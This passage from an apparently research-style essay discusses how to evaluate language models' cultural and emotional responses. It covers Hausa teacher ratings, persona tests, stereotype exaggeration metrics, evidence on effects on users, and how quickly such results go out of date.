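Questions in which culture should hardly matter are also useful for checking whether a model overemphasizes it. A Hausa teacher who loses his keys is probably just annoyed, so an answer about ancestral wisdom would be a mistake. Finally, the earlier tests for other communities need repeating, because a correction for one community can make answers about another worse. Aryabhatta answered 3 percentage points more of the questions about India than the model it came from, but 8 points fewer of those about the United States. A school in Kano might accept this kind of trade-off, but a company that serves Hausa, Igbo and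 Yoruba speakers with one model would need to know about it before release.

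## What agreement with native speakers does not show

Even if the teachers in the Kano test are a fair sample, the questions suit them, and they accept the corrected model's answers as often as they accept one another's, a school would still have to decide whether it wants a chatbot to give those answers, because the ratings only measure whether teachers accept them.

### A Hausa teacher or a Hausa teacher's assistant

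Ahmad and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer like a human with feelings who lived in Northern Nigeria. Most chatbot users give no such instruction, and they can get quite different answers. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) compared how a system called JEV answered questions about values as an American, as a Saudi and with no assigned identity. On a scale from 0 (the American answers) to 1 (the Saudi answers), the answers with no assigned identity were at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. A test of the Saudi persona would therefore be weak evidence of the answers a Saudi gets without assigning one.

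Testing the persona is still worthwhile. When a teacher asks for a classroom dialogue, or a novelist asks for a Hausa father-in-law character, the text should sound like a local person. An assistant needs the same knowledge to give advice. If it treats the pupil's remark "Musa" as friendly, it can't help the teacher deal with it. Speakers also know what people around them would feel, but few have a settled view of how software should behave.

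But an assistant isn't a member of the community, and people may not want it to act like one. A teacher who complains about the pupil probably wants help, and might find it odd if the assistant replied that it felt insulted too.

Native speakers similarly distinguish the language they use from the language they want an assistant to use. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) rewrote American English conversations in other varieties of English. They made a fuller version with the grammar that speakers use themselves and a restrained version with only the features that native linguists considered suitable for an assistant. Three speakers of each of six varieties then chose the reply they would prefer from an assistant. On average, they chose the restrained version in 80.65% of pairs and the fuller one in 4.23%. For Nigerian English, the figures were 91% and 8%. The speakers found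 some features of the fuller version exaggerated, so they might have chosen a better imitation more often. Even so, asking speakers only "Would a Nigerian write this?" could easily miss what Nigerians want from an assistant.

What people want also differs between cultures. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked 348 people to imagine an ideal future AI:

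| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling the AI, 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connecting with it, 1 to 5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Preferred an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |

An assistant that says "I would feel insulted" might therefore appeal to many of the Chinese participants and put off most of the European Americans. But the study's scenarios involved uses such as managing a home or protecting wildlife, not chatbots, and none of its participants came from a low-resource language community. Ge and colleagues also say they don't know whether these wishes predict how people behave with a real system.

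Later studies covered more countries, and their results depended on whether people were asked about human-likeness directly. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries, including 100 Nigerians, chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics. When asked directly, 76.2% said they would prefer a more humanlike AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 English speakers in 75 countries wrote about how an AI should behave. Only 15% mentioned human-likeness. Of those, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it.

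People who call a chatbot "humanlike" may not mean that it seems to have feelings, either. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32.1% mentioned the flow of the conversation and only 5.5% mentioned empathy.

Preferences also have a weakness as a target, because people judge a new assistant by the ones they know. Someone who has used only chatbots that write polished standard English may find any other style strange, and some speakers learned at school to look down on their own variety of a language. A developer who always followed such preferences might never offer these people another style.

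A model writing a classroom dialogue should write what a local person would say, while a tutoring program should respond the way local people want an assistant to respond. Researchers can ask speakers both "Would a Hausa teacher say this?" and "Would you want an assistant to say this to you?" If speakers say yes to the first question and no to the second, the answer follows the local norm for teachers but doesn't suit an assistant.

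### When most speakers accept a harmful norm

*CULEMO* counts GPT-4's answer that it would feel angry about an arranged marriage as wrong for Ethiopia, where the majority label was "neutral". This shows that GPT-4 misjudged the annotators' reaction, but not that "neutral" is the better response to a 19-year-old who doesn't want the marriage.

Humility is one reason to match the majority, since outsiders have often condemned family customs they barely understood. Many people whose parents suggest a spouse are free to refuse, and some prefer this to searching alone. An angry reply could also set a young woman against relatives she depends on for a home and an income. Where people expect to care for elderly parents at home, a cheerful suggestion to try a nursing home can sound like advice to abandon them, and there may be no nursing home nearby.

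A majority label counts every speaker equally, even though the norm may burden some more than others. Suppose that 80 of 100 speakers would accept an arranged marriage and 20 would object. If the sample includes 20 unmarried women under 25, and 15 of them object, a model that answers "I would accept it" agrees with 80% of the sample but only 25% of those young women. The custom of caring for parents can also divide a family, since a son may sincerely approve of it while his wife does most of the work.

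People within a community also object to its norms. Liu and colleagues grouped the norms and values that annotators had marked in posts by people in distress. Strict parenting was a common theme in both the Arab and the Chinese posts, and gender roles were another in the Arab posts. One Arab post complained that a woman was expected to depend fully on a man and her family. The researchers had searched for posts about mental health, so we can't tell from the collection how common such complaints are. Still, these examples show that a model shouldn't treat every complaint about a local norm as a foreign idea.

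One option is for the model to separate description from advice. Its reply to the 19-year-old can state that many families would expect her to agree, then help her think about what she wants, which relative might support her and what she might lose by refusing. This also fits Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's finding that 18% of their respondents objected to an AI that tries to influence users or is biased. However, telling a frightened person what most people accept can itself put pressure on her. If she faces force or violence, her safety matters more than whether the reply sounds local.

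The "I would feel..." format makes it harder to separate describing a reaction from approving of it, because a first-person answer seems like both. Researchers could instead ask "How would most people here feel?" and "What would you say to a niece who didn't want this?" They should also report the answers by age and sex, so that the majority's answers don't hide those of the people a custom harms.

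### Agreement through exaggeration

A model can score better by making a community more uniform than it is. Suppose that 60% of speakers would feel shame about an event and 40% would feel anger. A model that gives the two answers in exactly these proportions matches a randomly chosen speaker with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

A model that always answers "shame" matches 60% of the time. Counting matches therefore rewards the caricature.

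*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) looked for such caricatures of nationalities in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. It covered 110 nationalities, 22 from each of the United Nations' five regional groups. Each model had to answer as a person of each nationality and name the main emotion it would feel about each of 7,665 events from the 1990s survey that Turdubaeva and Lee also used. This made 843,150 combinations of nationality and event, and the researchers repeated the test with three wordings of the persona.

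The events were the same for every nationality, but the models' answers differed by region. They chose shame more often for Asia-Pacific countries, and fear, joy and disappointment more often for African ones. They chose embarrassment and regret more often for Western Europe, and frustration and disgust more often for Eastern Europe.

The models' explanations are more revealing. One event was a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house. When playing a Chinese person, Llama 3.2 answered "shame" and cited Confucian values. When playing an Indian, it answered "frustration" and said heated discussions were common because of family expectations. When playing an American, it answered "anxiety" because the argument might damage the relationship. Only the American answer gave a personal reason rather than a generalization about the culture.

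Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that the models overgeneralise cultural norms. The explanations support this, but the regional differences are weaker evidence because, with so many answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The survey also has about 1,095 events for each of seven emotions, so it can't show how often people in a country feel shame, or how much shame is too much.

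The researchers also limited the models to these seven emotions and checked whether they chose the one the writer had reported. Average accuracy by country ranged from 85% to 98% for joy and from 75% to 95% for sadness. For anger it ranged from 33% in Sweden to 66% in Malawi, and for shame from 20% in Australia and the United States to 65% in Malawi. Some event descriptions reveal the answer, such as one that includes "I felt ashamed of her behavior", so part of this accuracy comes from reading comprehension.

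Adding a gender to the persona seemed to raise accuracy where it fitted a stereotype, on anger for men and fear for women. That would be a clear example of a stereotype improving a score, but the published gains are oddly uniform. Accuracy on anger for men rose by exactly 5 percentage points in 15 of the 16 countries, and accuracy on fear for women rose by exactly 5 points in all 16. Separate measurements would normally vary more, so the gender results need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

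Accuracy for a single emotion can't show whether a model exaggerates that emotion, because a model that answered "shame" to everything would score 100% on shame. Researchers should also count false alarms, such as when a model asked to answer as an Indian person says "shame" about an event that made an Indian writer angry or sad.

Researchers can also adapt the slope that Eriksson and colleagues used to compare Algeria with Saudi Arabia. For a single question, it becomes a ratio:

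$$E = \frac{m_A - m_B}{s_A - s_B}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the shares of the model's answers that mention shame for communities A and B, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the shares of speakers who mention it. If 30% of speakers in A and 20% in B mention shame, but the model mentions it in 60% of its answers for A and 10% for B, $E$ is 50/10, or 5. A value above 1 means that the model exaggerates the difference. *Calibrated to Whom?* uses a similar measure for differences in values between Saudis and Americans. Models can also understate such differences, as the ones Eriksson and colleagues tested did.

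A model can also exaggerate a pattern within a single community. In the survey that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used, people rated pleasant engaging emotions, such as friendliness, higher than unpleasant ones, such as guilt, and the gap was wider in all six models' ratings. On average, the models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with one another but only 0.47 with people's. Agreement among models about what a Mexican would feel is therefore poor evidence that Mexicans would agree.

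### Imagined feelings and real ones

A teacher who is asked "How would you feel if a pupil called you Musa?" has to predict a feeling, and psychologists have found that such predictions are often wrong. People usually know whether an event would be pleasant or unpleasant, but they tend to overestimate how strongly they would feel and for how long.

People sometimes predict the wrong emotion when they imagine a situation. In 2001, Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked women to imagine a job interviewer who asked sexually harassing questions. Many expected to feel angry and to refuse to answer. Other women faced such questions in what they believed was a real interview. They were more likely to feel afraid than angry, and none refused to answer.

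A teacher who says he would feel insulted and correct the pupil might in fact just feel tired and carry on with the lesson. His prediction probably reflects his beliefs about how a teacher ought to react. That makes it good evidence of the norm, and a fair standard for a model that is supposed to know the norm, but weaker evidence of what Hausa teachers feel. Two communities could also give different answers but have much the same feelings, if people in one predict their feelings more accurately than people in the other.

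The 1990s survey partly avoids this problem because its participants described events from their own lives. But they relied on memory, and Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared the participants' remembered feelings with a model's answers about what it would feel.

A diary study would come closer to measuring real feelings. Each evening, teachers could write down what their pupils had done and how they themselves had felt and responded. Other teachers and the model would then predict those feelings from the descriptions of the events. If the other teachers were wrong as often as the model, the model's errors would show only that the task is hard. But diaries mostly capture common events, so a rare one, such as a son-in-law offering a handshake, might not appear for years.

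### Effects on users

There is very little evidence that a model with a higher score on these tests helps its users more or harms them less. The Hausa study, CULEMO, TALES and SPLIT did not track what happened to users. Even in Liu and colleagues' study of emotional support, annotators and psychologists judged the replies, not the people who had written the posts.

The closest evidence is about communication style. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) measured how much of an AI draft people kept, on a scale where 1 means all of it. Japanese writers averaged 0.904 for drafts in an indirect style that matched their culture and 0.869 for direct ones. Americans averaged 0.945 for direct drafts and 0.937 for indirect ones, a difference that could be due to chance. So if a model gets the style wrong, writers may still send most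 of its text under their own names. These figures don't show whether the recipients would mind.

People don't always trust an assistant more when it uses their own variety of English. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) asked people difficult questions about short videos and let them accept or ignore an assistant's suggestions. The 498 speakers of African American English trusted and relied on an assistant that used standard American English more than one that used their own variety. The 487 speakers of queer slang also relied more on the standard assistant, though they had a stronger sense that someone was there when the assistant used slang. Speech may differ from text. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), African American users favoured spoken chatbots with an African American voice and subtle dialect features, while text chatbots in the dialect did poorly.

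In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries versions of a chatbot that differed in how humanlike they were. People wrote more to the most humanlike version, but they didn't give it more points in a game that measured trust. In Brazil, humanlike features increased the trust people reported, while in Japan one of the versions reduced it. By contrast, *CompanionSim* (2026) found no significant differences between four countries in how people reacted to an AI's companion-like behaviour.

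A model's good fit with its users might even harm them. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic interviewed 80,508 users of its chatbot Claude. One user in South Korea said they had talked to Claude instead of a friend while the friendship was strained, because Claude understood their thoughts so well. The user lost the friend and called the choice stupid. Native speakers might still have rated those conversations highly.

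To find out whether the scores matter, researchers could randomly give Hausa speakers one of two versions of a model, one whose answers other speakers usually accept and one whose answers they often reject. Some weeks later, they would ask whether people had followed its advice, whether this had caused trouble at home and whether they felt better. The usual formula for the number of people per version is

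$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference to detect, in standard deviations, and the two constants give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A small difference of 0.2 requires about 392 people per version. The trust experiment had about 100 per version in each country, enough to detect a difference of about 0.4, so it could easily have missed smaller effects in Egypt or India.

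### How the results age

Most of the main studies tested models that were far from new by December 2026. These are some of them:

| Study | Models tested include |
|---|---|
| Havaldar and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Ahmad and colleagues, 2024 | ChatGPT, version not stated |
| *CULEMO*, 2025 | GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B |
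| *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, 2026 | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 |
| Chorna, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Bhagat and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Dai and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| Eriksson and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

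The scores don't apply to the models of late 2026. ChatGPT's mistake about first names in 2024 is a reason to ask a current model the same question, but it isn't evidence of how that model will answer. The finding by Eriksson and colleagues that models understate differences between societies is the most likely to still hold, because they tested the most recent models in the table, but it also needs a new test.

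The lessons about method last longer than the results for particular models. A model from any year can score below a program that always answers "neutral", and 18 raters leave a wide margin of error whichever model is tested.

Comparing a model's answers with speakers' answers is easier to repeat than having speakers rate its output. Researchers can put the same questions to a new model and reuse the speakers' answers, but ratings apply only to the texts that speakers read, so a new model needs new ratings. Since a new model may have memorised public questions, testing it and an old model on private ones would measure progress more fairly.

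Speakers' answers also go out of date. Most of the students who took part in the 1990s survey are now middle-aged, and a model whose answers differ from theirs may be right about students today. Before reusing old answers, researchers should ask current speakers some of the same questions to check whether the answers have changed.
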